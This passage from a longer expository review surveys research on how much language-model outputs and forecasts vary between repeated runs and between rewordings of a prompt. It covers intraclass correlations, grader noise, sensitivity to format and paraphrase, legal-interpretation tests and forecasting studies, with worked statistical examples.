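If a researcher tries each wording of a prompt only once, the forecasts will differ even if the wording has no effect, and the researcher may mistake that difference for an effect of the wording. Researchers can measure this run-to-run variation, called the noise floor, by repeating an unchanged prompt.

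Psychologists developed generalizability theory to handle many causes of variance at once. Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models that grade emails by English learners. It uses 7,200 simulated grades, covering three models, four wordings of the instructions, and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of one model with one wording had a median agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single grade fell to 0.74 once different wordings and models counted as sources of error. Because Kishore chose the variances, the example shows that agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability, but not how often it does.

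In real data, the balance between sources of variance varies greatly. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety test in which judge models rate other models' replies. The choice of judge caused 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score. Wording by itself caused less than 0.5 per cent, but differences in how wording affected each judge added 12.4 per cent.

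Haase and colleagues ran twelve models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 100 times on each of ten prompts in December 2025. These were the shares of variance for two qualities of the same replies:

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The rest of the variation came from models reacting differently to particular prompts. The prompt's large share for originality overstates prompt sensitivity, because five of the ten prompts added real instructions, such as to adopt a creative persona. The run's share tripled when the researchers counted ideas instead of rating them, so the spread in one quality may be a poor guide to the spread in another, even within the same replies.

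### The intraclass correlation

Researchers often summarise these variances in one number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions)

The intraclass correlation coefficient is 1 if runs on the same question never differ, and 0 if all the variance comes from differences between those runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers report it next to accuracy. In October 2025, the team tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on all 165 questions from a public set of GAIA, a test for agents, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. They ran each model 64 times on every question, and another model marked the answers right or wrong.

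On the hardest GAIA questions, the ICC rose from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5. Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more accurate. Their figures also allow a direct check, because with right-or-wrong marks, the chance that two runs on the same question get different marks is twice the variance within questions:

| Questions | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Pairs of runs with different marks, GPT-4o | Pairs of runs with different marks, GPT-5 |
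|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest | 0.56 | 0.77 | 16% | 11% |
| GAIA, middle | 0.66 | 0.75 | 12% | 13% |
| GAIA, hardest | 0.30 | 0.63 | 9% | 19% |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.50 | 13% | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's marks changed between runs twice as often as GPT-4o's, although its ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o answered only 6.6 per cent of these questions correctly. Because it nearly always failed, its marks seldom changed between runs and varied little between questions, and that low variance between questions made its ICC low. GPT-5 got 44.2 per cent right, and its success varied much more from question to question. The claim that GPT-5 is more consistent holds for the easiest GAIA questions but not for the hardest.

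A high ICC can also hide large swings on a few questions. Suppose the average forecasts for 100 questions have a standard deviation of 30 points. On 95 of the questions, the model gives the same forecast in every run. On the other five, it forecasts 10 per cent in half its runs and 90 per cent in the rest. The variance within each of those five questions is 40², or 1,600, but the average across all 100 is only 80. The ICC is 900/(900 + 80), or 0.92, which is excellent by most guidelines, even though a user who asks one of the five unstable questions is as likely to get 10 per cent as 90 per cent.

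The range of questions also affects measured reliability. In Żatuchin's data, the reliability of a five-run average, a measure closely related to the ICC, was 0.96 across 250 different questions about brands, but 0.27 (95 per cent interval 0 to 0.52) across five versions of one gift question. The two figures come from different studies and partly different models, but some gap is inevitable. Answers vary much less between versions of one question than between different questions, so the same run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the total variance.

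*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that some runs finish without a genuine attempt at the task, so it measures how often runs make one separately from how much scores vary among those that do. Forecasts need the same separation if a model sometimes refuses to give a number. Any spread between indices or scores should be reported with the flip rate or standard deviation of individual questions.

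### Subtracting the grader's variation

To measure how much the quality of free text varies, a researcher usually needs a grader, and a grader may score the same text differently the second time. If each reply gets one grade, then:

variance of the grades = run variance + grader variance

Grading every reply several times lets us separate run variance from grader variance. With K grades per reply, the run variance is the variance of the replies' average grades minus 1/K of the grader variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses an equivalent subtraction for panels of different judge models.

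*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test voice agents. A simulated caller makes a request, such as rebooking a flight, and the whole conversation is repeated several times. For four of the twelve systems, judge models graded each conversation three times. Differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40.4 to 80.4 per cent of the variance in these grades, and differences between repeated gradings of the same conversation accounted for 5.5 to 37.5 per cent.

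The judges' share of the variance was highest when they rated the conciseness of a system built on Google's Gemma-4-31B. Repeated conversations contributed 42.5 per cent of the variance and repeated grading 37.5 per cent. A researcher who graded each conversation only once would have attributed all 80 per cent to the system, nearly twice its real share. The judges' share was higher still in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where two small OpenAI models' own noise made up 44.7 per cent of the variance in their scores.

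Subtracting the grader's variance from the total variance requires more than a handful of repeats. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes three complete reruns of the agent Kimi 2.6, whose success rates had a standard deviation of 0.70 points. Regrading a fixed set of its transcripts three times gave 0.79. Complete reruns include the grader's noise, so they should vary at least as much as the regrades, but here the subtraction would give a negative variance, which is impossible. The settings may have differed slightly, but three results are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

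Repeated grading cannot remove a grader's consistent biases. The automatic scorer that Haase and colleagues used tended to rate longer ideas as more original, with a correlation of 0.35 between length and score. If one run produces longer ideas than another, part of the difference in their scores may reflect length, however many times the ideas are graded.

### How many runs are enough

The standard error of an average of k runs, which is its typical distance from the true value, is s/√k, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Bogavelli and colleagues drew samples of runs from the five they already had for each scenario, and compared the results with the average of the same five. This makes the uncertainty interval shrink too quickly, because it must reach zero at five runs. Their interval for task completion fell from 0.085 with one run per scenario to 0.034 with three, whereas the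 square-root rule would give about 0.05 with three fresh runs.

The *CoEval* (2026) paper gives the matching formula for reliability, known as Spearman–Brown. If single runs have an ICC of r, the average of k runs has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, eight runs would raise the reliability from 0.30 to 0.78.

Measuring the spread of choices takes more runs than one might expect. If seven out of ten runs give the same answer, the true share of runs that give it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Even ten identical answers are weak evidence of stability, because a model that answers differently a quarter of the time still gives ten identical answers in about 6 per cent of ten-run tests.

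When wording matters, it is usually better to add wordings than runs. For V wordings with R runs each:

variance of the average = wording variance / V + run variance / (V × R)

With the variances from the ceasefire example, twelve runs could give very different precision:

| Use of twelve runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 runs | 9.9 |
| 3 wordings, 4 runs each | 5.8 |
| 6 wordings, 2 runs each | 4.1 |
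| 12 wordings, 1 run each | 3.0 |

Running twelve wordings once each gives the most precise average, but it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from the wording. Three wordings are too few to estimate the spread between wordings well. In the ceasefire example, the 95 per cent interval for that spread runs from about 5 points to more than 60. Six wordings with two runs each are a sensible compromise, and Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings.

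Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculated the most that repetition could achieve on a programming test. In March and April 2026, they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two prompts and a usual temperature of 0.3. Repetition reduces the run variance but not the variance between problems, so the total variance can fall at most by this factor:

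1 + run variance / variance between problems

The median was 1.34. Repeating the runs indefinitely would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14 per cent, and the most variable model's by 23 per cent. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80 per cent of the problems, so there was little run-to-run variance to remove.

Wang reached a more favourable conclusion about repetition. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, prediction noise usually exceeded data noise, often by a factor of two or more. This is compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who studied single scores. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the data noise, which remains in a single score. On one programming test, Wang also found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data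 noise at 0.2. Both studies used questions with checkable answers.

A user with one question has no data noise, because the question is fixed. Variation between wordings then limits how much repetition can narrow the interval. In the ceasefire example, the factor is 1 + 10.67/97.33, or 1.11, so repeating one wording endlessly would narrow the interval by only 5 per cent.

Another way to choose the number of runs is to set a tolerance in advance. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, added repeats until they could predict the next average closely enough. If n runs have average x̄ and standard deviation s, the average of the next n runs should fall in this range 95 per cent of the time, where t is a standard statistical multiplier that shrinks as n grows:

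x̄ ± t × s × √(2/n)

Tests of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at temperature 0 rarely needed more than three repeats, but each repeat was an average over 100 or 5,760 questions. A single forecast needs many more repeats. The average of the next four runs of wording A could differ from the average of the first four by 7.3 points in either direction. With sixteen runs in each average and the same standard deviation, the margin would be 2.5 points.

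## Sensitivity to wording and format

People rarely word a question the same way twice, and a model's answer may depend on the wording. Prompt sensitivity is the part of instability that comes from changing a prompt's wording, order or format without changing its meaning. Most experiments on it use questions with an answer key, because a program can then score thousands of replies. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about open-ended judgments.

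### Equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. They wrote a small grammar for prompts made of fields, each with a label, a separator and a space for text, as in "Passage: …" followed by "Answer: …". The grammar can change capitalization, punctuation, spacing and the numbering of options, but it keeps the labels and the order of the fields, so equivalent formats contain the same words.

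There are far too many formats to test each one on a full set of questions. The search program, FormatSpread, instead tries a format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and gives more batches to the formats that look promising. It uses half of its budget to look for the most accurate format and half to look for the least accurate. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the two.

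Sclar and colleagues ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are all obsolete now. With ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points, which means that at least 76 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong. But this famous figure comes from an extreme task and is about ten times the median. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, although the search covered 320 formats.

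Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14 per cent of the time.

Moran Mizrahi and colleagues then tested wording rather than layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that they evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, and that paraphrases changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) added an index that needs no answer key. It takes the model's reply to one wording and measures how much the probability of that reply changes, per token, under another wording.

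### Newer measurements

Prompts often include a few worked examples before the real question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character that separates these examples, testing 30 options such as commas, hashes and line breaks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character.

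GPT-4o had an even larger spread, scoring 78.6 per cent with "@" between the examples and 33.0 per cent with "?". But its average over all the characters was 69.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and these figures imply that the question mark alone caused more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be less than 6 points, so GPT-4o was much steadier across the other characters than its spread of 45.6 points suggests. Specifying the separating character in the prompt helped Qwen2.5-7B, raising its score by 14.2 points.

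People rarely include worked examples when they ask a chatbot for advice, so rewording is closer to ordinary use. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave all six versions to 34 models and always took the most probable answer. On average, a model's answer varied across the six versions for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, depending on the question set.

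This does not mean that a user who words a question two ways has a 15 to 30 per cent chance of getting different answers. If one of the six versions draws a different answer, two versions picked at random disagree a third of the time. The average also includes many weak models, some of which scored no better than guessing. Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini were among the steadiest. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. It was −0.51 among smaller models, because some of the least accurate ones repeated the same answer whatever the wording.

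Unlike Mizrahi's team, Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of models. This may be because they drew a paraphrase at random for each question, so the effects of good and bad wordings largely cancelled out over thousands of questions. A single layout or separator, by contrast, applies to the whole test and can push every score in the same direction.

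The same cancelling can hide changes in individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models questions that required a written answer instead of a choice among options. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed any that had drifted in meaning. Human readers who looked at about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92 to 98 per cent of cases that both versions asked exactly the same thing. The newest models were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

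| Question set | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority grade over all wordings | Majority grade differs from original | Grade differs between any two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

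On SimpleQA, accuracy barely changed, but the majority grade differed from the original grade on one question in seven. The possible grades were "correct", "incorrect" and, on the two factual sets, "not attempted", so the figures understate instability by not counting changes from one wrong answer to another.

The results in the table may also overstate the effect of wording. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding so that any change would come from the wording, but commercial models can vary even at temperature 0, as GPT-4o did in tests by Atil and colleagues. The table has no noise floor, so the effect of wording cannot be separated from this variation.

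Surface errors in the material under judgment can matter as well. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied their effect on judge models. They started from 3,822 short passages about two named people, written by a language model in reply to questions such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. Each judge decided whether the passage pointed to one person, to the other or to neither. The researchers then added typing errors, informal spelling or missing punctuation at a level close to real messages, and counted how many decisions changed:

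| Judge model | Released | Missing punctuation | Typing errors | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | June 2026 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The newer models were far steadier. Size can't fully explain this, since Gemma-4-12B is only slightly larger than the two 8B models. GPT-5.4's flip rate hardly depended on how badly the researchers damaged the text. We would expect this if many of its flips were ordinary run-to-run noise, but confirming that would require repeated judgments of the clean text.

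With typing errors in the prompt, Llama switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and switched the other way only twice. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24. Llama's error therefore behaves like a bias, which averaging would not remove.

### An explanation from calculus

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings at the same layer, and let f be the log probability that the model then gives to a particular next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f by a straight line near h₀:

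f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ gradient of f at h₀ · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient records how strongly f responds to a small change in each number. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists of numbers can't exceed the product of their lengths, so:

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ length of the gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁

If either factor were close to zero, the wording would hardly affect the next token. Liu and Chu show that an image classifier moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. They expected language models to do the same with equivalent prompts, but found the opposite. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between two such prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the upper bound rose.

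The account also fits some differences between types of change. On open-ended instructions, typing errors moved one Qwen model's hidden state the most, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states for the original and changed prompts to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This supports a causal role for the distance, though we would expect removing the difference partway through the calculation to have some effect.

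However, the actual change can be small even when the upper bound is high. Suppose the gradient is (0.1, 0) and the hidden states differ by (0, 70). The bound is 0.1 × 70 = 7, but the actual change is 0.1 × 0 + 0 × 70 = 0, because the hidden states differ in a direction that doesn't affect this token. A straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may be too far. The experiments covered models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the theory concerns one token, not a whole chain of reasoning.

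It can still explain how rewording starts a fork. In the earlier interest-rate example, "inflation" (probability 0.55) usually led to "no" and "unemployment" (0.45) to "yes". Suppose a rewording moves the log-odds by 0.3 towards "unemployment". Its probability rises to about 0.52, and the overall chance of a "yes" rises from 41.5 to about 47 per cent. A user who samples would barely notice. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" because "unemployment" is now the top token. Most of the experiments above recorded only the model's top answer, so a small shift near a tie appears in their results as a complete reversal.

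### Failed matching and real changes

Strict scoring accounts for part of the measured sensitivity to wording. A program may accept "B" but reject "The answer is B", so a rewording that only changes the form of the reply looks like a change of answer. Chatterjee and colleagues criticise exact matching for this reason. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when the start of the reply had to match the expected answer. Sadrieh found that the gap between the best and worst wording shrank when the program only checked to which of the listed answers the model assigned the highest probability.

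Strict matching can't be the whole explanation, though. Sclar and colleagues based their main results on the probabilities of the valid options, which requires no text matching. Faghih and colleagues treated equal numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer and still found that grades changed. In the surface-noise study, fewer than 0.04 per cent of the replies were unreadable. Sadrieh also argues that choosing from a list can hide real instability, because people normally ask a model to write an answer without giving it options.

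Open-ended judgments have no expected answer to match, so the objection applies instead to measures that can mistake a change in style for a change in judgment. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that POSIX can do this, because two replies can mean the same thing and still have very different probabilities. They report that templates matter most in multiple-choice questions and paraphrases in open-ended ones. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the POSIX score for paraphrasing was 0.14 on multiple-choice questions and 0.66 on open-ended instructions. Paraphrases mattered most on open-ended instructions for six of the eight models, but not for the two OLMo models. These results show that paraphrases strongly affect what a model is likely to write, but not that they change its advice.

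A yes-or-no verdict largely avoids this difficulty, because the conclusion is easy to extract even when the question calls for judgment.

### Legal interpretation

American judges often ask how ordinary speakers of English would understand a legal text. The dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means, and suggested in a 2024 opinion that their vast training data could help answer that question.

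Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages the driver's GPS device. The model must decide whether the policy covers it, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". The disputes have no official answers, but an earlier survey had collected about 30 human judgments on each.

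The researchers asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions requested a "yes or no" or "no or yes" answer. Others asked whether the person was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the person was, or was not, covered. The last two versions offered the verdicts as options A and B, one in each order. A program converted every answer to "covered" or "not covered", so a consistent model would reach the same verdict all nine times.

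None of the 15 models came close. Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only 9 produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. The table shows how many of the 138 disputes had each level of agreement. The last column, calculated from these counts, is the chance that two different wordings give opposite verdicts:

| Model | 5 of 9 agree | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Flip rate |
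|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 | 31% |
| Llama-70B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 | 44% |
| Llama-1B, instruction-tuned | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would give a flip rate of 50 per cent. The small Llama model's flip rate was higher, probably because its answers hardly depended on the question. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A would reach "covered" under five of the wordings and "not covered" under the other four. The small Llama model's verdicts match that pattern almost exactly, so its changes of verdict don't reflect doubt about the meaning of a word.

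The difficulty of the wordings also matters. "Do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" is logically equivalent to the plain question, but many people would have to read it twice. Four of the nine wordings, three of which involved disagreement or negation, accounted for about 67 per cent of the minority verdicts. Even without those four, the models were unanimous in only about a third of cases. The survey participants saw only one form of the question, so nobody knows how often people would contradict themselves if they were asked it in different wordings.

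Agreement with the human readers also depended on the wording. The best result came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people considered a loss covered (R² = 0.60). With a cutoff fitted to the human answers, these probabilities predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes, compared with 61 per cent for always predicting "covered". For the large Llama model, R² was 0.52 with the plain question, but under one of the other wordings its answers ran against human opinion.

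The conference version, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), uses the same disputes, wordings and number of models. It argues that training on an enormous amount of text doesn't by itself prepare a model for this task, and that a party to a lawsuit could exploit the instability. The 2025 paper calls this "prompt shopping", in which a lawyer rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer, then shows the court only that reply. A low average flip rate would not prevent this, because the lawyer needs only one favourable wording.

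Neither version shows how today's best models would perform. The researchers included no reasoning models, and the models they tested gave their verdict in the first token, without reasoning. They accept that their results may underestimate what models can do. A current model that works through the negations might well answer all nine wordings consistently in the easy disputes. It is less clear that reasoning would settle the trampoline case, where the word itself is vague.

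### Making models less sensitive

One simple remedy is to have the model rephrase the question several times before it answers. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA and reported more correct answers for six of seven models. But it also made most of the models guess more often. GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent.

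Sadrieh's master's thesis, submitted in July 2026, compares ways to train models to ignore wording. It first distinguishes sensitivity in average scores from sensitivity on individual questions. Suppose wording A gets only the first of two questions right and wording B gets only the second right. Both score 50 per cent, so comparing averages shows no sensitivity, even though the wording changes the result on both questions. In Sadrieh's tests, an average of 54 per cent of the sensitivity on individual questions came from such interactions between wording and question, rather than from some wordings being better or worse overall. Searching for one best prompt cannot remove this part of the sensitivity.

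The usual way to reduce a model's sensitivity to wording is to train it on several wordings of each example. Each wording produces a gradient, a small correction to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), and training averages these corrections. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two wordings gave opposite corrections for 57 per cent of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the corrections.

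Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, reduces this cancellation. It discards the smallest corrections, then checks for each parameter whether the positive or negative corrections have the larger total size, and averages only that group. If three wordings produce corrections of +4, +2 and −3, the ordinary average is +1. The positive corrections total 6 and the negative one has size 3, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive corrections and gets +3. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards corrections at random instead of by size.

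The thesis tests these methods on two small models (Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B) and two larger ones (Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B). All were trained on 48 sets of examples and tested on 11 others with new kinds of task. On the small models, the two new methods roughly halved the variance between wordings of the same question. They also reduced the small Llama model's accuracy somewhat, but not the small Qwen model's. On the larger models, which were already much steadier, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh suspects this is because the larger models were trained with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

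Two existing methods that explicitly reward consistency did not reliably beat mixing many wordings into the training data, which gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. One method penalises a model for giving different answers to different wordings, and the other trains it to represent those wordings similarly. The penalty for different answers did best on Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it was worse than training on a single wording. Its effect also did not carry over well to new tasks, so it may help less with open-ended questions, where users constantly bring new tasks.

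Even after training, the gap between the best and worst wording on a task was still 34 per cent of the average score for Llama3.1-8B and 57 per cent for Llama3.2-1B. More consistent answers were not always correct. Sadrieh inspected six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially unstable. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to four of them under every wording, but one of those four answers was wrong.

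## How much forecasts change between runs

Recent language models usually repeat a probability forecast to within a few percentage points. On a minority of questions, the forecast varies much more, which reported averages tend to hide.

### Repeating the same question

Runs of a forecasting agent can diverge at many points because the agent chooses its own searches each time. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built AuditForecast, an agent that limits this freedom with fixed steps. It starts with a base probability p, using a statistical model if one suits the question, and converts it to odds, p / (1 − p). For each relevant piece of news, it then multiplies the odds by a number above 1 if the news favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no".

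One day in May 2026, for example, the agent forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 that day. A formula for daily price movements gave a probability of 23.6 per cent, or odds of 0.308. The agent multiplied these odds by 0.85 for weak overnight trading, by 0.78 because the price had repeatedly failed to stay above $300, and by 1.12 for strong recent earnings. This gave odds of 0.229, or a probability of 18.6 per cent.

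Cao and colleagues ran the whole process five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini, and it was below 10 points for all but two or three of the questions. When the same piece of news came up in several runs with GPT-5.4, the agent judged consistently whether it raised or lowered the odds in 86 per cent of cases. It is unclear how much the fixed steps contribute to the overall stability without the same test on an ordinary agent.

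Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested frontier models without any such structure. In October 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash estimated the chance that a late-stage cancer trial would finish rather than stop early, based on its public registry entry. Each model answered the same prompt six times for each of 150 trials. The median standard deviation was only about 2 points, but on 21 per cent of the trials, DeepSeek's answers jumped between 0 and 100, even though Fezzi had requested temperature 0.

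A median can miss such jumps. If a model repeats its forecast exactly on 79 out of 100 trials and reverses it on the other 21, its median standard deviation is zero. DeepSeek also had little room for small changes, because it answered 0 or 100 on 85 per cent of the 675 trials in the main test.

The 2-point figure may also understate how much the models' forecasts change between runs. The trials had already ended, and when Fezzi showed the models only a trial's design, they returned its exact registry number 43 to 69 per cent of the time. A model that has memorized a trial's outcome has less to judge, so its answers probably vary less.

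The prompt can also make forecasts more stable between runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict how finance chiefs at particular companies had rated their optimism about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They made three calls for each of 6,075 survey responses. The standard deviation between calls averaged 2.2 points, and about 96 per cent of the variance lay between survey responses rather than between calls. But if an executive had answered recent surveys, they listed those answers and the model's own earlier predictions in the prompt, and asked for a prediction in line with them. The model was also predicting a person's answer rather than an event.

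The 96 per cent figure implies an average variance between calls of about 11, or a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Three calls are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap between this and the average of 2.2 suggests that some predictions varied much more than others.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a larger spread with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. Their system retrieves news articles, summarises them, samples five forecasts and returns the median. To measure random variation for a study of fabricated news, they ran the system twice on 500 questions and changed only the random seed. Forecasts moved by 6 points on average, and 12 per cent of them crossed 50 per cent.

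That 6-point figure is the average gap between two runs. If the variation follows a bell curve, the average gap is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is about 5.3 points. That is close to AuditForecast's 4, but each of the small model's forecasts was a median of five samples, so its single forecasts may vary more. If all the variation came from those five samples, single forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If it came from the searches and summaries that the samples share, taking the median would have removed little of it, and the standard deviation for single forecasts would be near 5.

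The 12 per cent flip rate doesn't generalize to other systems. Only 15 per cent of the events happened, but the model's average forecast was 49 per cent. Many of its forecasts were therefore probably close to 50 per cent, where a small change is enough to flip a forecast to the other side.

When a model must answer yes or no, a small difference in judgment can reverse its answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each set of artificial financial data three times, deciding each time whether returns were predictable. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12 per cent of the time with Claude Opus, and 15 and 20 per cent of the time with OpenAI's Sol and Terra. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on 45 per cent of the data sets that contained no pattern, but on only 15 per cent of those with a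 weak one, which is less often than three coin tosses would agree (25 per cent). There were only 20 data sets of each kind, so these percentages are imprecise.

### The same swing at different probabilities

A spread of 4 points matters more when the probability is near 0 or 100 per cent than when it is near 50. A move from 2 to 6 per cent triples the odds, from about 0.020 to 0.064, while a move from 48 to 52 per cent raises them by about a sixth, from 0.92 to 1.08.

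For an insurer covering a possible loss of $1 million, a rise in risk from 2 to 6 per cent adds $40,000 to the average payout, as does a rise from 48 to 52 per cent. But a premium based on a 2 per cent risk covers only a third of the average payout if the true risk is 6 per cent, while one based on 48 per cent covers 92 per cent of it if the true risk is 52 per cent.

Common ways of scoring forecasts treat these errors differently. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. Each of the insurer's errors worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04², or 0.0016. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. On average, it penalises the error at 2 per cent about eight times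 as heavily as the one at 48 per cent.

If noise multiplies the odds by 1.22, a forecast of 50 per cent rises to 55 per cent, but a forecast of 5 per cent rises only to 6 per cent. Question sets with many forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent will therefore tend to have a lower average spread in percentage points, which affects comparisons between studies that use different questions.

### Rewording the question

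In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) reported that forecasts were robust to changes in the prompt. They built Prophet Arena, which continuously tests models on questions from prediction markets. On 100 events, they compared its usual prompt with a shorter version, a longer version and one rewritten by Grok 4. No model's Brier score varied by more than 0.01 across the four prompts.

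Overall scores can stay the same while individual forecasts move, as they did in the paraphrasing experiments on factual questions. Yang and colleagues also scored the average of each model's four forecasts, which makes it possible to estimate how far the individual forecasts moved. For any set of forecasts of the same event:

average Brier score of the forecasts = Brier score of their average + variance of the forecasts around their average

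GPT-5's four scores average 0.1615, and its averaged forecasts scored 0.160. The difference is 0.0015, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 points after the usual correction for a small sample. The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Brier scores under the four prompts | Estimated standard deviation between prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.159 to 0.165 | 4.5 |
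| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.169 to 0.173 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 to 0.172 | 6 |
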